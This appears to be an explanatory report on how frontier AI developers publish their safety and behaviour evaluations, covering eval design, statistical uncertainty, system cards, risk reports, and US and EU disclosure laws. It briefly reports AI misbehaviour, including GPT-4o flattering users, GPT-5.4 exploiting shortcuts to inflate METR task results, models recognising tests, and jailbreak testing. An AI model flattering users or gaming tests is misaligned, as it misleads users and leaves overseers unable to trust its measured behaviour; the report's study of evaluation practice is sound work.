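# Publishing the Evaluations Used to Test Frontier AI Products

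## What an evaluation contains and how much of it can be made public

An evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test that gives an artificial intelligence (AI) system set inputs and scores what it does. Companies that build "frontier" models, the most capable AI models, run suites of these tests and use the results to help decide whether a product is ready to release. Some tests check for dangerous behavior, such as helping someone build weapons. Others cover everyday conduct, such as whether a chatbot flatters people or how it responds to a user in distress.

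When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a report called a system card (some companies say "model card" or "model report") that describes its tests and gives the scores. It often keeps the tests themselves private. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) observe that these reports often give results from privately developed evaluations with little documentation. An evaluation has several parts, and a company can release some while holding back others.

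### The parts of an evaluation

A hypothetical company makes a general-purpose chatbot and worries that the chatbot flatters users by praising weak work and agreeing with mistaken claims. Researchers call this sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of it in 2025. To test for sycophancy, the company writes 200 conversations.

Each conversation is a test item, consisting of an input and whatever a grader needs to score the response. In one, a user pastes in a business plan that counts the same customers twice and asks whether to quit a job to pursue it. A note attached to the item records the double counting. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the rule of thumb that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on a good item. The user is wrong about something in all 200 conversations, which is a weakness because a chatbot that contradicted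 everybody would get a perfect score. Anthropic had the same problem when it tested web search in its Claude chatbot, and had to include both questions that call for a search and questions that do not.

The harness is the software around the model during the test, which sets its prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits. In the flattery test, it supplies the chatbot's standing instructions, plays the user's side of the conversation (usually with a second AI model) and saves a full transcript of each run. Harness choices can change a score substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%.

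A grader, which can be a program, a person or another AI model, then scores each response. Programs are cheap to run and consistent, but they reject valid answers in an unexpected form. People are the reference standard, but they are slow. AI models can grade open-ended text, but their scores vary between runs and someone has to check them against human judgement. Grading mistakes can affect a score more than the ability being tested. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where the grader rejected "96.12" because the answer key had more decimal places. After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and used a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

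Flattery has no answer key of that kind, so the invented company uses an AI grader with a rubric, a set of written criteria. A response fails if it endorses the user's mistake or leaves out the flaw recorded in the item. The metric, the rule that turns the 200 verdicts into one number, is the share of conversations that fail.

The last part is the launch threshold, a score set in advance that the product must reach before release. The invented company sets it at no more than 5% failures. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) compares evals to product requirement documents, in which product managers write down what a product has to do. A threshold expresses such a requirement as a number. For example, one sample criterion in Anthropic's developer documentation is that a content filter should flag fewer than 0.1% of 10,000 outputs as toxic.

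### What twelve failures mean

The grader marks 12 of the 200 conversations as failures. That is 6%, just over the threshold. But 200 conversations are only a sample of those that users might have, and a different 200 would have given a somewhat different count. A standard way to express this is the 95% Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With an observed rate p of 0.06, a sample n of 200 and z at 1.96, the value for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. The true rate could therefore be well below the threshold or about double it. Even with no failures in 200, the interval would reach 1.9%, so a test of this size could not show that a product met a 0.1% standard. Tests of this size are not unusual, though. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic's guidance for outside researchers, suggests at least 100 distinct items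 for complex multi-turn tests and at least 1,000 for simpler ones.

The interval also rests on the assumption that the 200 conversations are a fair sample of some wider population. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the broader population of similar questions, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov. If the company's staff wrote down whatever conversations came to mind, the interval does not account for how those conversations differ from what users type.

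It doesn't cover the rubric either. Suppose a product manager finds the rubric harsh and loosens it, so that a response passes if it mentions the flaw anywhere, even in half a sentence after three paragraphs of praise. Seven of the 12 failures now pass, which lowers the count to 5 and the rate to 2.5% (interval about 1.1% to 5.7%). The chatbot now meets its threshold, although it hasn't changed. A stricter rubric that also failed unearned praise might raise the count to 31, or 15.5%. Any of these figures could appear in a system card as "the flattery rate". This can happen without bad faith, since people often work out what they want from a grader only once they start reading outputs. *The Revenge of the Data Scientist* describes the work of Shreya Shankar and colleagues on this "criteria drift".

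The choice of metric also matters. If each conversation of this kind had the same independent 6% risk of flattery, a person who had ten of them would have about a 46% chance of encountering it at least once.

### Capability or behaviour, model or product

The flattery test is a behaviour test, which measures what a system tends to do. A capability test measures what a system can do, such as repair a piece of software, and the grader can often check the result by running the software. In *The case for evaluating model behaviors*, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt describes the usual way to test behaviour, which is to choose a range of situations, have a judge (often an AI model with a rubric) score the system in each, and average the scores. The choice of situations and the choice of judge are both open to dispute. The research group Transluce, in its essay *Toward a public science of model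 behavior*, points out that a behaviour test generally uses something measurable as a stand-in for a broader tendency or risk.

Low scores also mean different things on capability and behaviour tests. A low capability score may only mean that the testers did too little elicitation, the work of drawing out a system's best performance. With behaviour tests, the bigger worry is whether the test is realistic. In announcing a grant programme for research on users' wellbeing, Anthropic gives the example of a person in distress who does not mention self-harm until late in a long conversation. A test that scored only the first reply would miss the problem.

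Evaluations also differ in whether they test the model or the product. The model is the underlying system, which other companies can access through a programming interface (an API). A product evaluation tests what users interact with, including the company's instructions, tools, memory and filters. O'Reilly's *Evals are not all you need* warns product builders that benchmark scores for a model show what it can do in general, but not whether it works in their product. In the flattery test, a bare model might fail 6% of the conversations, while the same model with an instruction to be warm and a memory of the user's hopes might fail many more. Anthropic's wellbeing guidance tells researchers not to test through the API if the claim is about a consumer chatbot.

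Even a product evaluation usually assesses only the reply, not its effects on people, such as whether the user with the faulty business plan goes on to resign. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts tests of such effects in a separate category.

### Levels of disclosure

A company could publish none of this, all of it, or any part of it. The table lists seven levels of disclosure for the flattery test. Each level includes the ones above it.

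| What is public | What an outsider could check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the chatbot itself, by using it | Whether the company tests for flattery at all |
| That the test exists | Whether flattery is on the company's list of concerns | The result, and whether it affected the launch |
| The score | Whether 6% is better or worse than the figure for the last release | The number of conversations, the meaning of "failure", and whether the test was on the model or the product |
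| Method and configuration | The interval, the version tested, the threshold, and whether people checked the grader | The conversations and the exact wording of the rubric |
| Sample items with the rubric | Whether the definition of flattery is sensible and the samples resemble real use | Whether the other conversations are like the samples |
| All items with grader code | Whether the result holds up in a fresh run, under another rubric, or against a rival's chatbot | What the chatbot wrote in the company's own runs |
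| Transcripts | Whether the 12 failures and the 188 passes deserved their marks | Runs the company left out, and what managers made of the result |

A score published without details supports weaker conclusions than it seems to. A 6% failure rate, for example, could come from three failures in 50 conversations, which gives a confidence interval of about 2% to 16%. Scores with little or no supporting detail are common. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the results, such as the prompt or generation settings.

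There is already a fair amount of agreement on which details of an evaluation's method and configuration to include. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the number of items, the scoring method, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and how any AI grader compared with human graders or other automated ones. OpenAI's list for outside evaluators adds the budget and the checks for distorted results. An outsider with all these details could not repeat the flattery test, but could see that 200 conversations are too few to show which side of the threshold its result falls on.

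How much published samples help depends on how honestly the company chooses them, since a company that picks ten conversations by hand can pick its ten best. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post, suggests publishing a small "semirandom" subset with transcripts.

Publishing every item is a bigger step because it is hard to reverse. The items may end up in training data and inflate later scores (contamination), and they may help a model recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) draws a similar line between a benchmark's content, meaning its questions, answer keys and scoring rules, and its design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. Among existing benchmarks, Stanford's HELM publishes its prompts, outputs and scoring, while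 the company Scale AI keeps the datasets behind its SEAL leaderboards private.

Transcripts let readers check scores in a way that documentation cannot. Anthropic does not take its own scores at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. OpenAI reports that when the evaluation group METR tested GPT-5.4, the first estimate was that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. In the flattery test, a reader might find that the grader had passed a reply that mentioned the double counting but then called it a detail. Transcripts can also be the hardest part of an evaluation to release. If the company had drawn its conversations from real users, the transcripts would contain those users' business plans and even more sensitive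 information.

The levels describe what the public sees, and other readers can see more. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave hazardous details out of a public report, give them to an independent third party, and include that party's statement in the report.

### The question in dispute

The dispute is over how far down this table developers of frontier products should go, for which tests, and who should see whatever they do not publish. There are four main positions:

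- Developers should publish the whole suite, so that anyone can inspect, rerun and improve the tests, much as Transluce's essay envisages for open data on model behaviour.
- Developers should publish methods and results but keep the test items secret, which is close to what Truong and colleagues propose for benchmarks.
- Selected outsiders should see what the public cannot, a view close to that of Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who calls for independent safety audits in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).
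- Disclosure of any kind would tell the public little, because the tests are too weak a guide to how products behave in use.

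## What developers publish now and what the law requires

Developers describe their tests mainly in the system card that comes with a new model, in periodic reports on the risks of all the company's models, and on web pages of scores that they can update between releases. Publishing any of this was voluntary until recently. The law now requires some of it, at least for the largest companies and the most extreme risks.

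### System cards

A developer can disclose some tests much more fully than others in the same system card. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 is no longer the company's newest, but it is a useful example because it covers both dangerous capabilities and everyday behaviour.

The most open test in the card is HealthBench, which measures how well a model answers medical questions. Three months earlier, OpenAI had released HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, the scoring criteria doctors wrote for them and the grader's code, so anyone could rerun the test on GPT-5 or a rival model. For a test of virology troubleshooting, the card gave the scores, the number of questions (350) and their supplier, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, but the questions stayed secret. For tests of whether the model would refuse prohibited requests, the card gave a score for each category of request and a short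 definition of the metric, but not the prompts.

OpenAI published less about flattery. It ran the models on a fixed set of messages resembling those from users and reported a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model, where lower is better. The improvement looks large, but the card did not give the number of messages or the rubric, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval for it. OpenAI also sampled replies to real users during early trials and found 69% less flattery among free users and 75% less among paying ones. These are probably the most relevant figures in the card for judging how the chatbot behaves in use, but they are relative changes with no starting rate. A 69% drop could be from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%.

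Developers have sometimes released a model before publishing its card, or without publishing one. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. California has since defined "frontier model" in law by the computing power used in training, so developers there can no longer decide for themselves whether a model counts as one.

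### Results pages and risk reports

A system card describes a model at launch, but the model or the product around it can change afterwards. In May 2025, a month after GPT-4.1 came out, OpenAI opened a web page called the safety evaluations hub. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* presented the hub as a response to claims that the company was not taking safety seriously, and quoted OpenAI as saying the hub would let it share results on an ongoing basis.

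At launch, OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) had four groups of tests:

- whether a model refuses requests for disallowed content, such as hateful material or illicit advice;
- whether it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training;
- how often it makes factual errors, or "hallucinations";
- whether it follows the right instructions when those from different sources conflict.

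The hub's tests mostly cover ordinary behaviour, though flattery was not one of the four groups. The same tests appear in OpenAI's system cards, so the hub's main benefit is letting readers follow a score over time, but it does not let them inspect the test behind the score. OpenAI describes the results as one part of its decisions about safety and deployment, which leaves open how bad a score would have to be to stop a release.

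Anthropic publishes a much longer document, the Risk Report, every three to six months. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages and revealed an unreleased model more capable than the company's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low" for catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

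The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that the most serious disclosure was that, for the eleven months up to April 2026, filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not been running on contractors' chats. A published test score would not normally reveal this, because a product can do well in an evaluation with its filters on even if the company forgot to switch them on elsewhere.

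In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credited Anthropic with revealing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming, but only assuming the company was not silently leaving out the worst. Readers of a voluntary report generally have to make a similar assumption.

Readers can at least see where Anthropic has openly removed something. The company explained its practice in its Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It redacts text if publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. Anthropic's internal stress-testing team and technical staff could read the full version, and the company said that some external reviewers would too. Redactions vary in size. The contents list of the general Risk Report that Anthropic published the same month includes an appendix titled only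 "Appendix redacted".

The misuse reason is fairly easy to defend. The commercial reason gives the company more discretion, since it decides for itself how much public benefit is enough. One check is to have an outsider read the redacted text. For a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the redacted material and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of the February 2026 report, drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of the report with five passages that the public could not see. METR tried to mark where this private evidence had affected its conclusions.

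### Chinese developers

The documents described so far all come from American companies. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported on 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis found published safety results it could match to a specific model for 31 releases (3.6%). For only nine (1.1%) were the results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably had some disclosure, but no results that the firm could match to a specific model.

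The count gives equal weight to flagship models and minor variants, so it does not show what share of Chinese AI use involves models with published results. It also does not show that the other models went untested, since the companies could have tested them privately.

Some safety testing in China appears to happen without much publication. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, runs its own safety tests on Chinese models. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. But according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, most of the results CAICT reports are anonymised. The public can learn from anonymised results that some Chinese models carry high risks, but not which models to avoid.

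### What the law covers

None of the main legal and quasi-legal texts in the United States and Europe requires developers to publish test items. Most also cover only catastrophic risk, so they do not apply to the tests of flattery or of responses to distress that matter to most users.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What the public must be able to see | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments for each model | Catastrophic |
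| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (EU) | Voluntary means of complying with the AI Act | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | "Systemic", a somewhat wider category |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A safety framework, and a report for each model | Catastrophic |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Signed in September 2026, with the main deadlines in 2027 and 2029 | Information about registered auditors | Whatever is covered by the state law being audited |
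| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Bill, under revision | A framework, a report for each model, and a redacted audit report | Catastrophic |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 | Nothing | Mainly hacking, biological and chemical threats |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis from the month Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, sets out what they must disclose and to whom.

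A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, which thresholds it uses, and how it reviews the results when deciding whether to release a model. Before or at the launch of each new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. It can put these in a system card. A developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold only has to publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, and intended uses.

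The committee notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer therefore does not have to give the number of test items, the grading method or a measure of uncertainty, all of which are part of the STREAM reporting standard. A developer could probably satisfy the law by naming a test, giving the result in a sentence and saying what followed from it.

Some information goes only to the state. Companies often use models internally before releasing them, and may never release them at all. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks of this internal use, by default every three months. Legislators removed provisions from an earlier version of the bill that would have made those assessments public and required independent audits from 2030. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office,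 usually within 15 days. California's public records law does not apply to these reports, but the office will publish anonymised totals from 2027.

Developers may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Even a short published summary can therefore break the law if it misleads readers about that risk.

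The definition of catastrophic risk excludes nearly all product behaviour. It covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. If a chatbot praised the business plans of a million users and they lost $2,000 each, the $2 billion in losses would not qualify, because they would not come from a single incident or from any of those kinds of contribution.

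### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those with the most capable models follow its chapter on safety and security. That chapter distinguishes more sharply than SB 53 does between what developers tell regulators and what they tell the public.

Under the code, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, without redactions except where national security law requires them. The report explains how the developer identified and tested for serious risks, and includes random samples of inputs and outputs from the relevant evaluations. So officials get something close to the "sample items" level of disclosure, without the risk of hand-picked examples.

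Developers that sign the code need only publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only to the extent necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They can remove material that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The necessity condition is loose enough that two signatories could publish quite different amounts.

The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest to flattery, but its definition covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, so a chatbot that tells one user that a bad plan is good would not normally qualify. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health.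 A developer might conclude that its chatbot's effect on distressed users was such a risk, but that would be its own judgement, and the code would still not require it to publish the conversations used in the test.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and imposes similar duties. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers must publish a basic transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, and large developers must also publish a safety framework and make fuller disclosures at launch. Developers must send the state quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks of internal use.

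The state has already set up much of what it needs to apply the law. Large developers must register through an online portal by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. In November, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new research centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help review the companies' frameworks. Unlike the mandatory summaries, its work could produce evidence that does not come from the developers.

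### Auditors in California and Illinois

California then regulated the people who check developers' work. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes as the first state rules on who may audit AI. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and bars them from auditing their own earlier work. From 2029, auditors must register before selling audits of compliance with state AI law in California. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks.

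Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, though the laws make it easier to find a qualified outside auditor. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says that the industry should not be left to grade its own homework. Developers have an incentive to get an audit because a court can treat it as relevant, though not conclusive, if somebody sues over harm from their model. An audit report must cover its scope, results and limitations, and say whether the company kept to its own safety standards. The auditor must keep the report for ten years.

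That may change. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that the state should set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. These proposals, set out in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), are not law. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Illinois has gone further in one respect, as the first state to require annual independent audits of compliance with its frontier AI rules, starting in 2028.

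### The FRONTIER Act

No federal law is equivalent to SB 53. The main candidate is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It borrows California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, so it too leaves out everyday behaviour.

The federal proposal would be somewhat stricter on disclosure than California's SB 53. A developer launching a frontier model would have to publish information about each assessment of catastrophic risk and its results, in a machine-readable format. It could redact on much the same grounds as in California, but would have to send the unredacted version to an official in the Commerce Department, whereas SB 53 only requires it to keep a copy.

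Large developers would also have to pay for an independent audit every year and publish a summary with a redacted copy of the report. The auditor would be entitled to see everything reasonably necessary, although the developer could restrict note-taking or require that documents be read on the developer's premises. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed organisation to assess them continuously and report to the government at least every six months. To get a licence, the organisation would have to tell the Commerce Department which benchmarks and methods it planned to use. The sections on transparency and licensing do not require anyone to publish the test items.

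The bill's future is uncertain. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. One sticking point is whether federal law should override state law. The original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as transparency and audits. Trahan's outline of 19 November would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but the full revised text was still unavailable at the end of the month. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

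### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short accord at the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of oversight they agreed to: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive reports from the other three.

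The reports go to the board, and the accord contains no commitment to publish them. It also has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that it does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. The accord is worded more broadly than the state laws in one place, where it says companies should have controls to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Read literally, that covers a chatbot that flatters people when it was not supposed to. But the accord's specific concerns are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into other systems.

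The government has been no more open about its own tests. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House did not plan to publish the framework it was drafting for vetting frontier models before release. Only companies that might take part in the voluntary process would know the details.

### Rules on everyday behaviour

Some laws do regulate ordinary product behaviour, but they come from a different area of policy, the protection of children and vulnerable users. Since 2025 New York has required operators of AI companions (chatbots designed for ongoing personal relationships) to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm. In October 2026 the state adopted another law, in force from June 2027, that restricts emotionally manipulative or sycophantic responses to minors. California's SB 1119 requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent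 child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

These laws cover much of what the frontier-model laws leave out, at least for children. To comply with New York's limit on sycophancy, for example, a company will probably need a test like the flattery one described earlier, with its own rubric and threshold. But a limit on a chatbot's behavior does not by itself require the company to show parents the rubric or the threshold.

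## The case for publishing the whole evaluation suite

The most open position is that developers should publish their tests in full, including the items, rubrics, grader code and transcripts. The argument for it has four parts. A score means little to people who cannot see the test behind it. Outsiders can spot missing cases only if they can read the existing ones. Rivals can copy a good test only if its documentation is public. Finally, nobody can judge the evaluators' work unless their evidence is public too.

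Even people who make these arguments accept some exceptions, and no leading developer appears to have published its whole suite. But some have released individual tests, and how outsiders used them is the best evidence on whether the argument is right.

### Scores without reasons

Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the website AI Lab Watch, made a version of the first point in a mid-2025 post about company reports on dangerous capabilities. The companies reported results that often looked worrying, then concluded that the model was safe enough, usually without explaining why. OpenAI, for example, reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its o3 model. The model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, and it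 did not say what result would have changed that conclusion.

Companies could have resolved that complaint with better explanations, without publishing test items, but Stein-Perlman's complaint about elicitation is harder to resolve that way. Companies often did too little to draw out their models' abilities, and readers could not tell how much this had lowered the scores. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, but METR had already got 0.51 from the same model. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Outsiders can make corrections like these only if they have the tasks.

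Some of this has changed since 2025. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their thresholds for catastrophic risks, and Anthropic explains its reasoning at length in its Risk Reports. But a reader who knows the threshold may still be unable to tell whether the test was hard enough.

Stein-Perlman proposed in 2024 that companies publish their tests unless the tests contain dangerous information or their solutions are likely to end up in training data. In those cases a company should share them privately with governments, other developers and outside evaluators. The exception for dangerous information is fairly narrow and mostly affects biological and chemical tests. The training data exception is much wider, since almost any public test could end up in training data, and a company that took the exception literally could withhold most of its suite.

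### Tests that outsiders can change

Transluce's essay on a public science of model behaviour focuses more on everyday conduct, such as how a chatbot talks to a vulnerable user. Transluce thinks developers should not alone decide what counts as bad behaviour and which situations to check for it.

Like the flattery test described earlier, the tests Transluce proposes use simulated users and an AI grader with a rubric. Designers can make the simulated situations as realistic as possible, or vary one detail at a time to find out what triggers the behaviour. Transluce wants people to look at real examples before they write the rubric, and to keep checking for new behaviours as new models come out. Testers should use the same procedure across companies and over time, changing only one part at a time so they can tell what caused a change in the score.

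Outsiders could then point out flaws in any part of this, add situations, score the existing transcripts with a different rubric, or measure a behaviour the designers had not considered. In the flattery test, the failure rate was 2.5%, 6% or 15.5% depending on the rubric. With the transcripts, a reader could work out all three figures instead of accepting the one the company chose. A psychiatrist might notice that none of the 200 users showed signs of delusion, write 30 conversations in which the user did, and run them on several companies' chatbots.

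Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* suggests that outside experts might have caught the flattery problem in GPT-4o that OpenAI's own testing missed. That is a guess, but a missing test is easier to notice when the list of tests is public.

Transluce is mainly asking for shared public tools and tests, which people could build without waiting for companies to open their internal suites. Making these public tests realistic is difficult, though. One of Transluce's examples of a realistic test is OpenAI's practice of sampling new replies to contexts from de-identified user conversations. OpenAI could not easily publish those conversations, so some of the most realistic tests may also be among the hardest to make public.

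### Evidence that rivals and critics can use

The points about rivals and evaluators come mostly from debates about catastrophic risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is writing about the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Ajeya Cotra works with METR but was giving a personal view. Many people want outside evaluators to verify companies' safety claims, but Cotra thinks this is premature because the claims are too vague to verify and the science is too young. What is needed first is much more concrete evidence, and investigators should publish as much of it as they can so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions. Cotra calls this "evidence transparency" and expects three benefits:

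- Companies would learn from each other. Competition and legal worries make it hard for them to share details privately, so their researchers read rivals' system cards and risk reports, which rarely have enough detail to copy a method.
- Scientists outside the companies could help to set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but have much less to gain from moving fast.
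- Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Cotra admits that readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, and that limited staff time and companies' trade secrets rule out full transparency. METR's August 2026 report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, included a methods appendix but not the prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader could still interpret the evidence about as well as its authors. That may be true, but a rival trying to repeat the work would probably want the prompts, so the report illustrates the third benefit better than the first.

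In 2023, before there were many such tests to publish, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* for publishing tasks, testing frameworks and results. The main objection at the time was that this would speed up AI development by attracting investment and giving researchers ideas. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times larger than that harm. METR, then called ARC Evals, had just described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without releasing transcripts, and Christiano wanted it to become considerably more open. The worry about investment probably matters less now, because investors hardly need test results to see that AI is valuable.

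### What outsiders did with HealthBench

OpenAI published nearly everything about HealthBench, the medical test it released in May 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the simulated users in the test's 5,000 conversations include members of the public and health workers. OpenAI generated some of the conversations with AI, got others from people trying to make models fail, and selected for difficulty. It worked with 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries and who wrote rubrics containing 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation.

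Each criterion has a number of points, positive for something a good reply should include and negative for a mistake. An AI grader takes the criteria one at a time and decides whether the reply meets them. The score for a conversation is:

points for all criteria met ÷ total positive points available

The model's overall score is the average across conversations, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

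Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* documents a version of the benchmark that the UK AI Security Institute hosts, and gives a simplified example of the scoring. A woman with type 2 diabetes says her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is scared of needles. A reply gets 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for saying how to monitor safety, 6 for addressing her fear, and 4 for sending her back to her doctor about the dose. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. A reply that does everything right gets all 22 points. One that ignores her fear but is otherwise right gets 16 (73%), and one that covers everything but invents clinical information gets 14 (64%). Because the scoring is published, a doctor who thinks invention deserves a much bigger penalty can object to the 8-point figure specifically.

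Outsiders have checked OpenAI's scores and produced their own. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's grader and settings to test GPT-4.1 on the 1,000 hardest conversations and got 0.157, almost the same as the published 0.16. Inspect Evals ran 250 conversations with a cheaper grader and got 0.505 for o3, well below OpenAI's 0.60. The grader may explain much of the gap. When *HealthBench-Psych* used three AI graders to score 20 models on a different set of conversations, the graders ranked the models almost identically, but the most lenient gave scores about 0.12 higher on average than the strictest.

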